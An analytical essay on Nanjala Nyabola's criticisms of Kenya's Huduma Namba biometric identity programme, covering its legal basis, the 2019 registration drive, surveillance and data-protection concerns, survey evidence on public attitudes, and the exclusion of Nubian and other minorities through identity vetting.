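# Nanjala Nyabola's critique of Kenya's Huduma Namba digital identity programme

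## What was Huduma Namba, and where did Nyabola write about it?

Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number", was a Kenyan government programme to register everyone in the country in a single database and give each person a unique identity number. The database was officially called the National Integrated Identity Management System (NIIMS). It relied on biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images, to recognise people. The main registration drive took place in April and May 2019. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that the programme could not proceed without proper data protection safeguards. From 2023 the next government replaced it with a different system, Maisha Namba.

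The Kenyan writer and political analyst Nanjala Nyabola was an early critic. From February 2019 she argued that the state was coercing people into the database, that Kenya lacked the laws to restrain its use, that it exposed people to surveillance and commercial use of their data, and that old exclusions would continue under the new system. Those arguments depend largely on details of the law and the registration drive.

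### A national register by amendment

Kenya already had an identity system. Citizens normally get a national identity card at 18. They use it to deal with public and private services and to apply for jobs, driving licences, bank accounts and SIM cards, according to The Conversation's *Why Kenya's digital ID roll-out must face up to data protection risks*. The card descends from the kipande, the identity document that the British colonial government forced African men to carry. Since 2005 the state had also been running an Integrated Population Registration System, which was meant to reduce duplicate records and cut costs, according to *Huduma Namba kwa Huduma Bora* (2019) ("service number for good service"), slides on the official programme that are hosted by KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network.

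Attempts to go further had failed or stalled. CIPIT's *Beyond Technical Soundness* (2020), a policy brief from a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists them. In 2007 a government task force planned to add a unique number to the identity card, but this never happened. A court challenge ended a 2009 contract with the company OT-Morpho to print new cards. A new attempt began in 2011 but had stalled by 2014.

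NIIMS began with the president's Executive Order No. 1 of 2018, and CIPIT dates the start of the exercise to June of that year. The National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament, then passed the enabling law on 20 November 2018. The president signed it on 31 December, and it took effect on 18 January 2019. The dates for the law come from the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020).

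The law was the Statute Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act, an omnibus law that changed many statutes at once. In KICTANet's mailing-list discussion *law to start listing of Kenyans' DNA*, one contributor said it ran to about 86 pages and amended more than 20 laws, and thought the changes to registration were substantial enough to need their own Act. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a Kenyan minority descended from Sudanese soldiers in the British colonial army, made a similar complaint in court, arguing that Parliament should use such laws only for minor and uncontroversial corrections.

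The new provisions were added to the *Registration of Persons Act*, a law about identity cards. Although the Act applies to citizens aged eighteen or over, according to the text on Kenya Law, the amendment added section 9A, which created a population register of all citizens and all registered foreigners living in Kenya.

Under Section 9A, the system was to assign each person a number, collect registration data from other government databases, and verify people's identities. It was also to support the printing of identity cards, passports, birth and death certificates, driving licences, work permits, refugee cards and student cards, and the government could merge several of these into a single document. A principal secretary, the senior civil servant in the ministry responsible for registration, controlled the system.

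The Centre for Internet and Society's *Digital ID Kenya case study* calls NIIMS a foundational identity system, the specialist term for a register that establishes who a person is for every purpose. A functional system, such as a register of drivers, serves a single purpose. The plan was to link the functional systems to the foundational one, and both the convenience of the programme and the worry about it come from that link.

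The amendment also changed what the state could record. Its definition of "biometric" covered fingerprints, hand and earlobe geometry, retina and iris patterns, voice waves, and DNA in digital form. Citizenship Rights in Africa's *Kenya* (2019) reproduces the other additions, which let officials record a person's GPS coordinates and the land reference, plot or house number of their home. The old Act had required a person's "declared race or tribe". The amendment replaced this with the county of birth or residence, which critics of the programme should probably count in the amendment's favour.

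The government said it would not collect DNA or GPS coordinates. The Nubian Rights Forum acknowledged this in its petition but answered that the amendment itself placed no limit on what the database could hold. Both statements can be true, because a later government could use a legal power that this one had said it would not use.

### The 2019 registration drive

The Interior Ministry announced mass registration in February 2019. Registration began on 2 April and was due to run for 45 days, until 18 May. After that, assistant chiefs, the lowest tier of local administration, would keep registration kits for latecomers. Biometric Update's *Kenya national biometric enrollment project reaches 8 million people* gives these dates and notes that the exercise left out children under six.

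Everyone else was expected to register, including foreign residents and Kenyans living abroad. Nyakundi, who was studying in the United States and later wrote a thesis on the programme, recalls travelling from Washington State to the Kenyan embassy in Washington DC after the government said the diaspora was not exempt. It was less clear whether the law required anyone to register, and CIPIT found that state officers gave conflicting accounts of this throughout.

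To register, people had to bring identity documents that the state had already issued, so the new register depended on the old ones for its basic facts. *What lies behind the fears of digital identity*, from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network on internet rights, describes how registration staff turned away Nyangi, an 18-year-old, because she lacked papers. Her mother, who has since died, had given birth at home and never obtained a birth certificate for her.

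About a third of the way through the drive, at least 8 million people had enrolled. In May 2019 the government put the total at about 36 million, according to Research ICT Africa's *Kenya's transition to digital ID not without risks*. That is a little over 70 per cent of the estimated 49.7 million people living in Kenya at the end of 2017, though the comparison is rough because the drive also covered Kenyans abroad.

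This is a very large number for a few weeks' work. It shows that the state could reach most of the population, but it is weaker evidence that people wanted a Huduma Namba. Nyakundi's mother asked about it in every phone call, half as a joke, and feared losing government services without it. The physical cards drew much less interest. Research ICT Africa reports that, after printing began in late 2020, the government said only about 300,000 of more than 2.2 million people had responded.

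### The government's case

Officials defended the programme mainly on administrative grounds. In July 2018 the minister for information and communications technology, Joe Mucheru, said that government needed "a single source of truth", a central reference for data about citizens that every agency could use. Wanjohi (2018) reported in *Gov't to Launch Central Digital Identification System for All Kenyans* that the government planned one database for children and adults to make services more efficient. Mugo, who presented Kenya's programme at the identity conference ID4Africa in 2019, and President Uhuru Kenyatta also used the phrase "a single source of truth".

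Huduma Namba was meant to address a real problem. When each agency keeps its own register, citizens have to prove the same facts repeatedly, and the agencies' records can disagree. Officials also described the number as a condition for universal healthcare and a help in allocating public resources. Nyakundi's thesis lists fighting fraudulent identity documents and terrorism among the other official aims. Outside the government, the opposition leader Raila Odinga endorsed the programme, and the Child Welfare Society of Kenya and the Terror Victims Support Initiative took the government's side in court.

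The promise of less fraud depends on deduplication, which means making sure each person appears in the register only once. A computer compares a newcomer's fingerprints with those already on file and scores how closely they match. Two prints of the same finger never match perfectly, because sweat, finger position and ageing alter the image, so the operators must choose a score above which the system treats two prints as belonging to one person.

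Anand Venkatanarayanan, a cyber-security specialist who testified for the Nubian Rights Forum, told the High Court that both high and low thresholds cause errors. With a very high threshold, say 99 per cent of points matching, a person whose fingers have aged can enrol a second time. A low threshold makes the system reject some genuine newcomers as duplicates. He added that biometric features are stable after about the age of 15 but highly variable before it, which matters because the register enrolled children from the age of six.

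Venkatanarayanan was a witness for one side and drew heavily on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. His conclusion that NIIMS would bring no demonstrable benefit is much stronger than his point about thresholds. Any biometric system involves that threshold trade-off. The number of Kenyans it would have affected depends on error rates, and a register with some errors may still contain fewer duplicates than the separate registers it replaces.

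### Nyabola's texts

Nyabola is an independent writer and researcher in Nairobi who works on technology, media and society. CIPIT's website profile, *Nanjala Nyabola*, lists two master's degrees from Oxford, in African studies and forced migration, a law degree from Harvard, and research posts at the Overseas Development Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. She writes about the Huduma Namba dispute as a participant, because she was also an advocate who worked with affected communities at the time.

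Her book *Digital Democracy, Analogue Politics* came out in 2018, before the registration drive, so it offers a way of thinking about the programme rather than a critique of it. Nyabola (2019) summarised the book in an interview of the same title with Tony Roberts of the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute. She described a conflict between two sides of Kenya: the country of mobile money and online campaigning, and a political class that resists change and profits from corruption and manipulated elections. In her account, giving such a society more technology does not fix it.

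The interview also shows where some of her suspicion about personal data came from. Citing local reports, Nyabola said that the governing Jubilee party had spent 6 million dollars on the British firm Cambridge Analytica in the 2017 election, more than the estimated 5 million that a presidential candidate spends on an entire campaign. Asked at the end whether she was optimistic, she called herself apprehensive and spoke of "a panopticon that's run by a government" without its citizens' interests at heart. (A panopticon is a prison designed so that one guard can watch every inmate.)

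Nyabola's earliest text on the programme itself is a February 2019 Al Jazeera article, "If you are a Kenyan citizen, your private data is not safe". Business Today's *Al Jazeera's 'erroneous' Huduma Namba report draws State's ire* names Nyabola as the author and quotes the article, and Mwakilishi's *Huduma Namba Not Linked to MasterCard, State House Says* confirms the title and author. Nyabola wrote in the article that "Anyone who does not register will be denied government services", and pointed out that Kenya had no data protection law.

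She also wrote that the government had agreed with Mastercard to link the number to a prepaid payment card. Nzioka Waita, chief of staff at State House, the president's office, called this false and "poor journalism". He said Nyabola had confused Huduma Namba with Huduma Kenya, a separate government service programme with its own payment option. His specific denial is a reason for caution about the Mastercard claim, but it does not address her points about coercion and the missing law. On the missing law, Waita replied only that a data protection bill was on its way.

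The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, published a commentary on Huduma Namba in March 2020. Nyabola's authorship of it is unconfirmed, so anything found only there is weak evidence of her views. The commentary is easy to confuse with *Tyranny by Database in Kenya*, an unsigned piece that the foundation's Gunda Werner Institute published in November 2019. There is no reason to attribute that piece to Nyabola.

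There is better evidence for a research paper on the history of Kenyan identity documents. CIPIT's website has an unsigned abstract titled *Kipande, Kitambulisho, Huduma Namba* (*kitambulisho* is Swahili for an identity document). It proposes to trace state registration from the colonial period onwards and argues that the basic flaws of these systems are political, not technological. The centre's 2020 policy brief cites a forthcoming paper by Nyabola and Isaac Rutenberg with almost the same title but a different subtitle. The two are very probably the same project, so the argument would be Nyabola and Rutenberg's joint work. The paper seems never to have been published.

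On 28 October 2020, Nyabola discussed the programme online with Christiaan van Veen and Victoria Adelmant of New York University's Digital Welfare State and Human Rights Project. Holly Ritson, then a law student at the university, wrote an account of the conversation in *Seeing the Unseen*, from the university's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ). Ritson's account is the fullest single statement of Nyabola's objections, but it is mostly paraphrase and quotes only a few of her phrases, such as her description of Huduma Namba as "layered over a history of exclusion".

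Nyabola (2024) wrote about language in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, an article in the journal *Technology and Regulation*. She explained that her experience as a researcher and advocate around Huduma Namba had prompted the work. Campaigners who spoke to communities in Swahili kept having to switch to English for "privacy" and "surveillance", because there were no Swahili terms in common use. Kenya's digital laws and policies had no official Swahili translation either. She argued that people who cannot follow what a law does cannot effectively challenge it or take part in making it, as the constitution envisages. With a grant she received in December 2020, she brought together language experts from Kenya and Tanzania to agree on translations for 52 terms.

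The article is a practitioner's account written several years after the events, and it discusses Huduma Namba only briefly. In that passage, Nyabola says that "critics" accused the government of ignoring old patterns of discrimination, though by then she had been making the same accusation herself for years.

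## Why did Nyabola see the database as a means of control?

Nyabola objected to a compulsory register run by a state that faced few legal limits on how it used personal data. She made the argument mainly in two texts. Her February 2019 article for Al Jazeera, *If you are a Kenyan citizen, your private data is not safe*, covers the registration drive, the lack of a data protection law and the state's record. Her March 2020 commentary for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Is Data the New Oil?*, is more about money and power.

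The commentary is probably hers. The foundation's conference report *Digital Self-Empowerment, not Digital Colonialism* (2020) refers readers to "Nyabola's commentary" on the Kenyan identity system. It also quotes her saying that people generate data "just by virtue of our existence", which is nearly the same wording as in the commentary.

### Registration under threat

The government planned an initial 30-day registration exercise in several counties. Nyabola wrote that the threat to deny services to anyone who did not register "isn't governance, it is blackmail".

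Her full sentence, though, was about forcing people to sign up for "a financial product", by which she meant the Mastercard payment card. This is the weakest part of the article, because Mastercard's prepaid Huduma Card belonged to a separate scheme with the government. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Powers Cashless Efficiency In Kenya* reported that this scheme would automatically enrol cardholders in the national health insurance and social security funds. In February 2019, as the hashtag #ResistHudumaNamba spread, some online defenders of Huduma Namba argued that the new number would be linked to the card, according to Techweez (2019). The two schemes also shared the word "huduma", so the confusion is understandable.

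Nyabola included the government's denial in her article but added that there was "credible fear" of a later merger, citing similar schemes in countries like Nigeria. Citizen Digital's *State House says Huduma Namba card not linked to MasterCard* quotes that passage alongside the State House rebuttal. The government repeated the denial in November 2020, when a fake card with a Mastercard logo circulated online. Its spokesperson, Cyrus Oguna, then published the real design, as Nairobi News reported in *Kenyans livid after govt uses 'unKenyan' photo on Huduma Namba sample* (2020). None of these reports contains evidence of a deal that covered the identity number.

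In the October 2020 talk that CHRGJ reported, Nyabola criticised the government for relying on threats and intimidation. She argued that a government offering a real benefit should be able to explain it well enough for people to sign up willingly. This objection to coercion doesn't depend on the payment card, because the threat concerned registration itself.

She also objected to how the government introduced the programme. Kenya's constitution requires public participation in legislation, and Nyabola argued that a ministry could not create a new legal hurdle by "roadside declaration", meaning an announcement that gives the public no time to reflect and respond. The ministry had used a press conference and social media. Her article does not mention that Parliament had already passed the amendment creating the register. The ministry therefore had some statutory basis, although it was less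 clear that the statute allowed officials to withhold services.

The amendment itself strengthens the objection. In *Kenya Government mandates DNA-linked national ID, without data protection law* (2019), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, criticised Parliament for passing the amendment in an omnibus law without public discussion.

The government consulted the public on a fuller Huduma Namba Bill only in July 2019, after the mass registration. According to *A Single Source of Truth*, a book chapter based on fieldwork in Kenya, the event took place at a civil service college on the edge of Nairobi that minibuses barely serve, and the audience of about 100 came mostly from legal and civil society groups. Mustafa Mahmoud, who attended, later called it "a boardroom meeting". The High Court was asked to decide whether Parliament had consulted the public enough on the original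 amendment.

Nyabola's objection about data protection was the hardest to answer, because the government did not dispute that Kenya lacked a data protection law and could only point to a bill under discussion. Parliament passed a law later in 2019, after the mass registration, so millions of people had given their fingerprints before they could know what rules would apply to them.

### The 2017 servers and digital colonialism

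Nyabola argued that the state had a bad record with personal data, which may have made the missing law matter more. Citing the research group Tactical Tech, she wrote that voter registers were on sale during the 2017 election and that politicians used them to text and call voters. Citing the campaign group Privacy International, she wrote that police and other security agencies routinely received mobile phone data, which facilitated arbitrary arrests and extrajudicial executions. She also mentioned everyday complaints, such as those of women harassed by security guards who had demanded their contact details at building entrances.

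Her main example was the dispute over the 2017 election servers. The opposition asked the Supreme Court to have them opened and checked for fraud. By Nyabola's account, the electoral commission's lawyers replied that this was impossible because the servers, which held data on 19.2 million voters, were in France. The French company that had supplied the technology, Safran Morpho (later IDEMIA), controlled them. The court then annulled the result.

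*The (un)making of electoral transparency through technology* (Passanti and Pommerolle, 2022) draws on interviews and observation of the same election and supports much of this account. Kenyans voted on paper, but a tablet from Safran Morpho registered voters, checked their fingerprints and transmitted the results. Nobody had arranged to pass the necessary knowledge on to the commission. About a week before the vote, police found the body of Chris Msando, the commission's technology director. The company's employees ran the system at a rehearsal a few days later, and a member of an advisory committee told the researchers that the commission's technicians could not.

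This is good evidence that the commission depended on the company, but weaker evidence for Nyabola's claim that the company owned the voters' data. The opposition's fraud allegations were about the transmission of results, so the trouble over access does not show who held rights over the fingerprints. Nyabola was careful at first, writing that the company "apparently" owned the information and that she knew of no public rule against making money from it. But she then called Kenyan electoral data "a product for digestion and monetisation" without showing that anyone had sold it.

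Nyabola used the case to explain digital colonialism, a term from her 2018 book. In the article, it means a private company in one country gaining political power over the citizens of another for its own economic benefit. On this view, a company has such power if a country cannot check its own election without the company's help, even if the company does not rule any territory.

At a conference in Washington in January 2020, she used the term more broadly, applying it to governments as well as companies that turn personal data into a commodity. Later that year she asked why British voters could reject digital identity systems at home while British companies supplied them to developing countries.

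Huduma Namba fits the narrower meaning rather poorly. A Kenyan civil servant controlled the database, and IDEMIA supplied the tablets for registration. *A Single Source of Truth* records a letter of 7 June 2021 to the Kenya Human Rights Commission, in which IDEMIA insisted that it had provided only devices and had not developed any software, including NIIMS. The company had an interest in playing down its part, but if its account is right, Huduma Namba did not repeat the dependence of 2017, when the supplier also ran the system.

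IDEMIA supplied only devices but still faced a legal claim in France. According to *DNA and GPS Coordinates, Please*, a law journal note (Agathis, 2026), one French and two Kenyan organisations brought the claim under a 2017 law that requires large French companies to plan against human rights abuses linked to their business. The case went to mediation, and IDEMIA updated its plan.

The broader meaning fits better because it covers a state that profits from its own citizens' data, but it makes "colonialism" less precise, since no foreign power has to be involved.

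### From a census to a named record

Nyabola's evidence that the Kenyan state might want to profit from the data came from the High Court hearings in the Nubian case. According to the Böll commentary, a lawyer asked Jerome Ochieng, the senior civil servant in the technology ministry, whether the government would use the data only for identification. He replied that "data is the new oil". Nyabola took this as a refusal to rule out commercial use, which seems fair. But it was one remark under questioning, and it doesn't show that the government planned to sell anything.

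Nyabola's deeper complaint was that personal data is unlike oil because people don't choose their fingerprints, irises or nationality, and cannot stop producing this information about themselves. If a state forces them to hand it over and then earns money from it, she argued, their identities become "free and compulsory labor".

She contrasted the database with a census, which she described as anonymous. A government planning schools needs to know how many children live in a district, but it does not need a permanent file on each child. The contrast is less sharp than she suggested, because census takers often write down names. A census is anonymous because the government publishes only totals and the law normally restricts any other use of the forms. A population register, however, is designed for finding a particular person's record.

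A shared number makes it easier to link a person's records. Suppose an official wants to find out about a woman who organised a protest, and has only her phone number. If every register uses its own numbering, the phone company identifies her by her SIM card, the tax authority by a tax number, the health fund by a membership number and the land office by a plot number. The official then has to match these records by name and date of birth, although spellings vary and many people share a name.

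If all four registers also hold her Huduma Namba, someone with access to them can use the number in the phone company's record to find her employer, her hospital visits and her home. Without a shared number, linking *n* registers to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 sets of matches, which is 45 for ten registers. A shared number reduces that to ten links, one for each register.

Kenyans already used their identity cards to get SIM cards and open bank accounts, so the old identity number partly linked registers, and the change would have been smaller than this suggests. Such a link can also help the woman in the example, because a hospital can use it to confirm her insurance without asking for more papers.

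Several legal limits would get in the official's way:

- Under a rule of purpose limitation, the health fund could use her hospital records only for health insurance.
- Data minimisation would stop agencies from collecting details they don't need, such as the GPS coordinates of her home.
- If the official needed a court order, a judge would have to hear the reason for the search first.
- Access logs and an independent regulator would make it easier to catch an official who searched anyway.

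Mozilla noted that the data protection bill then before Parliament included purpose limitation and data minimisation. The constitution already gave people the right not to have information about their private affairs "unnecessarily required or revealed", as quoted in Privacy International's *State of Privacy Kenya*. But that right, which dates from 2010, did not stop the sale of voter registers in 2017, if Nyabola's account is correct. A data protection law could fail in the same way if nobody enforced it.

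Agathis and Nyabola disagree about how much safeguards can achieve. Agathis argues that digital infrastructure is ethically neutral, and that its effects depend on the goals of the people who run it, the regulation and the political setting. Nyabola rejected the idea that technology is "morally neutral" in her 2019 interview with Tony Roberts. They would probably have agreed about Kenya in 2019, when the safeguards were missing. In her Al Jazeera article, Nyabola asked only for the government to suspend the programme until it had consulted the public further. But a good data protection law would not address all of her criticisms in the Böll commentary, because she also objected there to reducing people to the data points that a state finds useful.

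### Was it a surveillance system?

Nyabola made her strongest statement about surveillance and Huduma Namba in the Böll commentary, where she wrote that vast data collection gives states "tremendous powers of surveillance and public control" without any way to opt out. Mozilla made a similar claim about what a state could do, warning that the central database "creates an opportunity for mass surveillance" because records of where people used their identity could reduce their anonymity.

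Neither text documents a case in which officials used NIIMS to spy on someone. The abuses Nyabola cited involved how officials and politicians had treated other data, namely phone records and voter registers. Her remark about a government-run "panopticon" was about digital politics in Kenya generally.

It was still reasonable to worry about this risk, partly because officials presented the database as a security measure. In January 2019, after a terrorist attack at 14 Riverside Drive in Nairobi, The Standard's *New State registry raises fears over data protection* reported that the project was among the proposed remedies for insecurity. In a brochure quoted by The Next Web (2019), the government blamed criminals posing as Kenyans for abusing the old registers. Checking for forged documents is a legitimate use of a population register, but without a data protection law, the limits on such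 checks were unclear.

Nyabola also doubted that citizens would get much in return. Paraphrasing the Kenyan analyst Nanjira Sambuli, she asked why a government that had not built schools or hospitals for 60 years would start once it knew where the owner of a set of fingerprints lived. She thought collecting data let the government look busy while it neglected harder work. She put the cost at 6 million US dollars, but that figure is doubtful. The Star's *Poor journalism State hits back at Aljazeera over Huduma Namba story* (2019) put it at about 6 million shillings, roughly a hundredth as much.

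### What Kenyans thought of the trade

Many Kenyans seem to have expected more from digital identity than Nyabola did. *Who Wants to be Legible?* (Garbe, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,072 respondents in four regions. "Legible" means easy for the state to identify and track. The effect sizes come from Garbe and colleagues' 2023 working paper of the same title, which reports 2,073 respondents.

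Interviewers surveyed people in person in June and July 2022, shortly before a general election. About half lived in Nairobi, and the rest in the Mount Kenya, Nyanza and Garissa regions. Each person saw three pairs of imaginary digital identity policies and chose one from each pair. They also rated every policy from 1 to 4 on how much they supported it and how willing they would be to register. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers switched five policy features on or off at random so they could estimate the effect of each one separately.

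| Feature of the policy | Effect on choice (percentage points) | Effect on support (1–4 scale) | Effect on willingness to register (1–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays benefits through the ID | +13.8 | +0.36 | +0.34 |
| Agencies share data to improve services | +11.6 | +0.34 | +0.34 |
| Security agencies have unrestricted access to biometric photos | +9.0 | +0.29 | +0.26 |
| Voters need the ID to register | +7.7 | +0.25 | +0.22 |
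| Automatic tax registration | +0.7 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The researchers had expected the last three features to put people off. But respondents preferred policies that gave security agencies unrestricted access over those that required consent or a court order. The effect of tax registration on choice was too small to distinguish from zero. Across all the policies, respondents said they were somewhat or very likely to register about two thirds of the time.

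Many people apparently saw a risk in giving security agencies free access but accepted it, perhaps because they wanted better protection after years of terrorist attacks. When a policy included such access, worry about the police using personal information rose by 0.70 points on a four-point scale, and worry about punishment for political views rose by 0.49.

Opinion also varied with each group's history with the state. Security access raised the chance of choosing a policy by about 6 percentage points less among Somali Kenyans, whom the police have targeted heavily, than among everyone else. Among Luo respondents, whose leaders have long been in opposition, security access increased fear of punishment for political views by 0.18 points more than among others and reduced confidence in data privacy. Garbe and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that surveillance features could discourage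 opposition supporters from taking part in politics. The survey measured fears, so it doesn't show whether people would actually stay away from a protest.

The results give reason to doubt that most Kenyans shared Nyabola's view of the database. They are weaker evidence on whether she was right, since people can support a policy that later harms them or their neighbours. People may also judge hypothetical policies more favourably than ones they have experienced. *Citizen Experiences With DPI* (2024), a brief on the move to Maisha Namba, reports that some people were strongly sceptical, citing the government's earlier digital projects and the risk of misuse.

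The experiment did not test coercion, because none of its hypothetical policies threatened to cut off services for people who did not register. Its results may even support Nyabola's case on coercion. If the promise of better services makes most people willing to register, the government probably needed threats less in 2019 than it seemed to think.

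## Why did Nyabola expect the new number to keep old exclusions?

Nyabola thought Huduma Namba would do little for Kenyans who wanted to register but could not, because people needed existing identity papers to enrol, and the state had long made those papers hard for certain groups to get. In her October 2020 talk, as CHRGJ reported it, she traced the problem to the colonial period.

### From the kipande to the identity card

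In 1915 the colonial government passed the Native Registration Ordinance, which required African men aged 16 and over to give their fingerprints and carry a certificate called the kipande, which they wore around the neck in a metal case. It was mainly a way to control African labour. In *Toa Kitambulisho! Evolution of Registration of Persons in Kenya*, an article for the Nairobi magazine The Elephant, Atellah (2019) writes that the kipande carried employers' comments on a man's competence, which affected his pay.

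Some accounts date the kipande from 1915 and others from 1921. The law dates from 1915, but the government enforced it only after the First World War. Atellah dates enforcement to 1919 and 1920, so 1921 is slightly late.

In Nyabola's account, independent Kenya's government kept the kipande system and made it compulsory for all men over 18. However, Weitzberg (2020), in *Biometrics, Race Making, and White Exceptionalism*, describes how the colonial government replaced the kipande in the late 1940s, after decades of African protest. The new system required fingerprints from people of all races, and some white settlers objected. Independent Kenya therefore inherited the kipande's successor. Nyabola's broader point still holds, because compulsory fingerprinting outlasted both the kipande and colonial rule.

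Kenya's national identity system did not include women until 1978. Since Kenyans needed an identity card to open a bank account or buy or sell property, many women presumably had to depend on male relatives.

The kipande forced papers on men whose labour the colony wanted, whereas Nyabola's concern in 2020 was that officials refuse papers to people who want them. Weitzberg notes that the kipande law did not apply in the Northern Frontier District, and that the authorities usually exempted people they classed as "non-native", including Somalis. Some of the communities that now struggle most to get a card were never part of the kipande system.

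The stronger link is the idea that every Kenyan belongs to a tribe with a home area. The 1919 registration rules required a man's tribe, location and father's name, according to Popula's *Registering Natives* (2019). Officials who vet applicants today ask similar questions.

Nyabola also objected to recording ethnicity at all, because it implies that ethnicity is crucial to a person's relationship with the state. Recording it was dangerous, and *A Single Source of Truth* cites testimony that attackers used identity cards to pick out members of rival ethnic groups after the disputed 2007 election. But her objection applies more to the older cards than to Huduma Namba, because the 2018 amendment had dropped the question about race or tribe.

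### Vetting

Any Kenyan citizen can in theory demand an identity card at 18, but Nyabola said that in practice people from border communities must go back to their father's home village, where the local chief decides whether they belong. This is particularly hard for Somali and Maasai Kenyans. Some Somali Kenyans could not get a card, so they registered as refugees to receive services. This probably weakened any later claim to citizenship, because the state then had a record of them as foreigners.

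Nubians face a different difficulty because the state has treated them as foreigners since colonial times. The British brought their ancestors, who were Sudanese soldiers, to Kenya in the early 1890s, refused to let them return home and classed them as aliens. The Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary wrongly says that these ancestors fought for the British in Kenya's independence war, which came about sixty years later. The mistake makes a community that had been in Kenya for generations look like a product of the fight against independence.

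The same commentary quotes the Nubian analyst Kedolwa Waziri as saying "we are not even allowed to die." Waziri (2019) explains the remark in *The Ones Who Are, But Don't Exist*, a first-person essay for The Elephant. She applied for an identity card at 18, seven years after her father's death, with her birth certificate and a copy of her mother's card. Her father, a Nubian, had applied for decades without success before giving up.

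The chief told Waziri's mother that "all foreign tribes must be vetted" and gave them a list of further documents. Waziri had to produce the identity cards of her father's parents, her father's death certificate, her school transcripts and her immunisation card. She also needed a copy of her building caretaker's identity card, with a signed note that she lived there. The caretaker wanted a bribe. At the vetting, one member of a council of elders tried to make her sing the national anthem in Swahili.

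Some of these documents did not exist. Her grandparents had no identity cards, and her father had no death certificate because he had never had a card. The chief then advised her to swear an affidavit that her father had not died a Kenyan citizen, and to apply using only her mother's details. She signed the affidavit and got her card.

Waziri thinks she succeeded partly because her mother came from a different ethnic group. An applicant with two Nubian parents could not have used the same affidavit, and Waziri's Nubian cousins were not even trying to get cards.

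This is one person's experience, but other evidence supports it. In 2007 the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights described discriminatory gatekeeping, corruption and fraud in the issuing of identity cards. The state has a legitimate reason to check that applicants are Kenyan. But Waziri writes that many young Nubians save up for bribes or claim to belong to another tribe, so vetting may be better at stopping honest applicants than dishonest ones.

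A refusal can also pass from parent to child. Talk Africa reports that a Nubian without an identity card cannot get a birth certificate for a child, who then lacks the papers to apply for a card at 18. This is not always so, since Waziri had a birth certificate although her father had no card. In 2011 an African Union committee on children's rights found that Kenya was violating the African children's charter, and warned that vetting put Nubian children at risk of statelessness.

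The number of people vetting affects is uncertain. The 2019 census counted only 21,319 Nubians, though activists think many hide their identity. Yasah Kimei of the Nubian Rights Forum said in 2021 that close to 5 million Kenyans faced discrimination in getting documents. Namati, a legal aid group, also puts the number in the millions. Both organisations campaign against vetting, and their figures look like estimates rather than counts.

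### How an old refusal carries over

*A Single Source of Truth* reports that, under rules from 2020, an adult enrolling in Huduma Namba had to provide a birth certificate, birth notification, identity card or passport number. Waziri had an identity card by 2019 and could enrol like most other Kenyans. At 18, before vetting, she had only a birth certificate. On paper, this would have been enough, so Nyabola's claim that vetting would still block access seems too strong for people in that position. But Waziri's grandmother, who had no proof of citizenship, could not have met the rules.

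Much also depended on the assistant chiefs and their juniors who ran the registration. *A Single Source of Truth* found that they repeated the gatekeeping familiar from identity card applications. The government's instructions were also confusing. In April 2019 the interior minister, Fred Matiang'i, told listeners of a Muslim radio station that people without papers should come to a registration centre anyway. He promised that anyone who applied for documents would get them during the 45-day drive, which was not very credible to someone whose father had applied for decades.

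A government spokesman later acknowledged that ten per cent of applicants could not register because they had no identity card or birth certificate. If about 36 million people enrolled and none of the rejected applicants came back with papers, roughly 4 million were left unregistered.

This number doesn't measure ethnic discrimination alone. Nyangi, the young woman in APC's account, lacked papers because she was born at home. In Biometric Update's *Kenya's Huduma Namba digital ID scheme could exclude millions of citizens*, the Nubian Rights Forum itself said that distance and cost kept other Kenyans from getting cards. Officials also reportedly enrolled people without documents in areas where citizenship was less contested. If that is true, missing the same documents mattered more in some places than in others, which supports Nyabola's argument.

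Kiilu argues in *Indirect Discrimination* that vetting Nubians violates the constitution's ban on indirect discrimination, which covers neutral rules that fall more heavily on one group. The concept applies well to the document requirement, because asking everyone for a birth certificate or identity card treats them alike only if they had a similar chance of getting one.

The last part of the mechanism is the link to services. In an interview excerpted in The Star's *All you need to know about Huduma Namba* (2019), Karanja Kibicho, the senior civil servant in the interior ministry, said that people without a Huduma Namba would have no access to government services that required documentation. He added that this was already true for people without an identity card. His reply is reasonable, because a person who could not vote or get a passport before Huduma Namba would be no worse off on those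 counts.

But the new system could have closed off the ways people cope. Waziri's great-uncle managed to get an identity card many years ago. His relatives use it for mobile money, his bank account is "basically communal", and he enrols other people's children in school. Her father's burial permit carries the great-uncle's name and identity number, though the great-uncle is still alive. If every office checked fingerprints against a central register, the family could no longer borrow his identity. The government would see that as a success against fraud, but his relatives would lose their only access to some services.

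This harm remained hypothetical, because the government never actually linked Huduma Namba to any services.

### Worn fingerprints and cataracts

Nyabola also expected biometric technology to fail some people who did have papers. In the Böll commentary, she wrote that women who lift hot pots from the fire might burn off their fingerprints, and that farmers might wear theirs away. She said Aadhaar had struggled to collect data from tens of thousands of rural Indians because they had no usable fingerprints or had cataracts that made iris scans worthless.

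Tens of thousands is a tiny share of the more than 1.3 billion people Aadhaar has enrolled. But people enrol only once, and if a clinic or benefits office also checks fingerprints at each visit, a farmer who enrolled without trouble can fail later, when her fingers are more worn. As an illustration, if 1 per cent of 36 million registered Kenyans failed such checks, that would be 360,000 people. The harm would also depend on whether staff could identify them in some other way.

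The cataract example is less relevant to Kenya. Registration agents in Nairobi in April 2019 scanned fingerprints and photographed faces. Kenya's law also allowed iris scans, but cataracts would have mattered only if the government had started using those scans.

The fingerprint problem has occurred in Kenya at least once, though in security vetting rather than Huduma Namba. The Elephant reported on Noor, a man in north-eastern Kenya who failed vetting in 2019. The authorities said the database had recorded his fingerprints as "deformed fingers". Police had arrested him many times, and in 2024 he missed his father's funeral for fear of another arrest.

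### Could a database repair this?

Nyabola argued more broadly that the causes of exclusion are political. In the Böll commentary, she wrote that Huduma Namba was little more than a cosmetic change for Nubians, who were asking the state to treat them as equal citizens. In *National digital ID initiatives have a trust problem* (Nyabola, 2021), she argued that digital identity only makes governments more efficient at what they already do, so a government that uses its identity system to discriminate against minorities will do so more efficiently.

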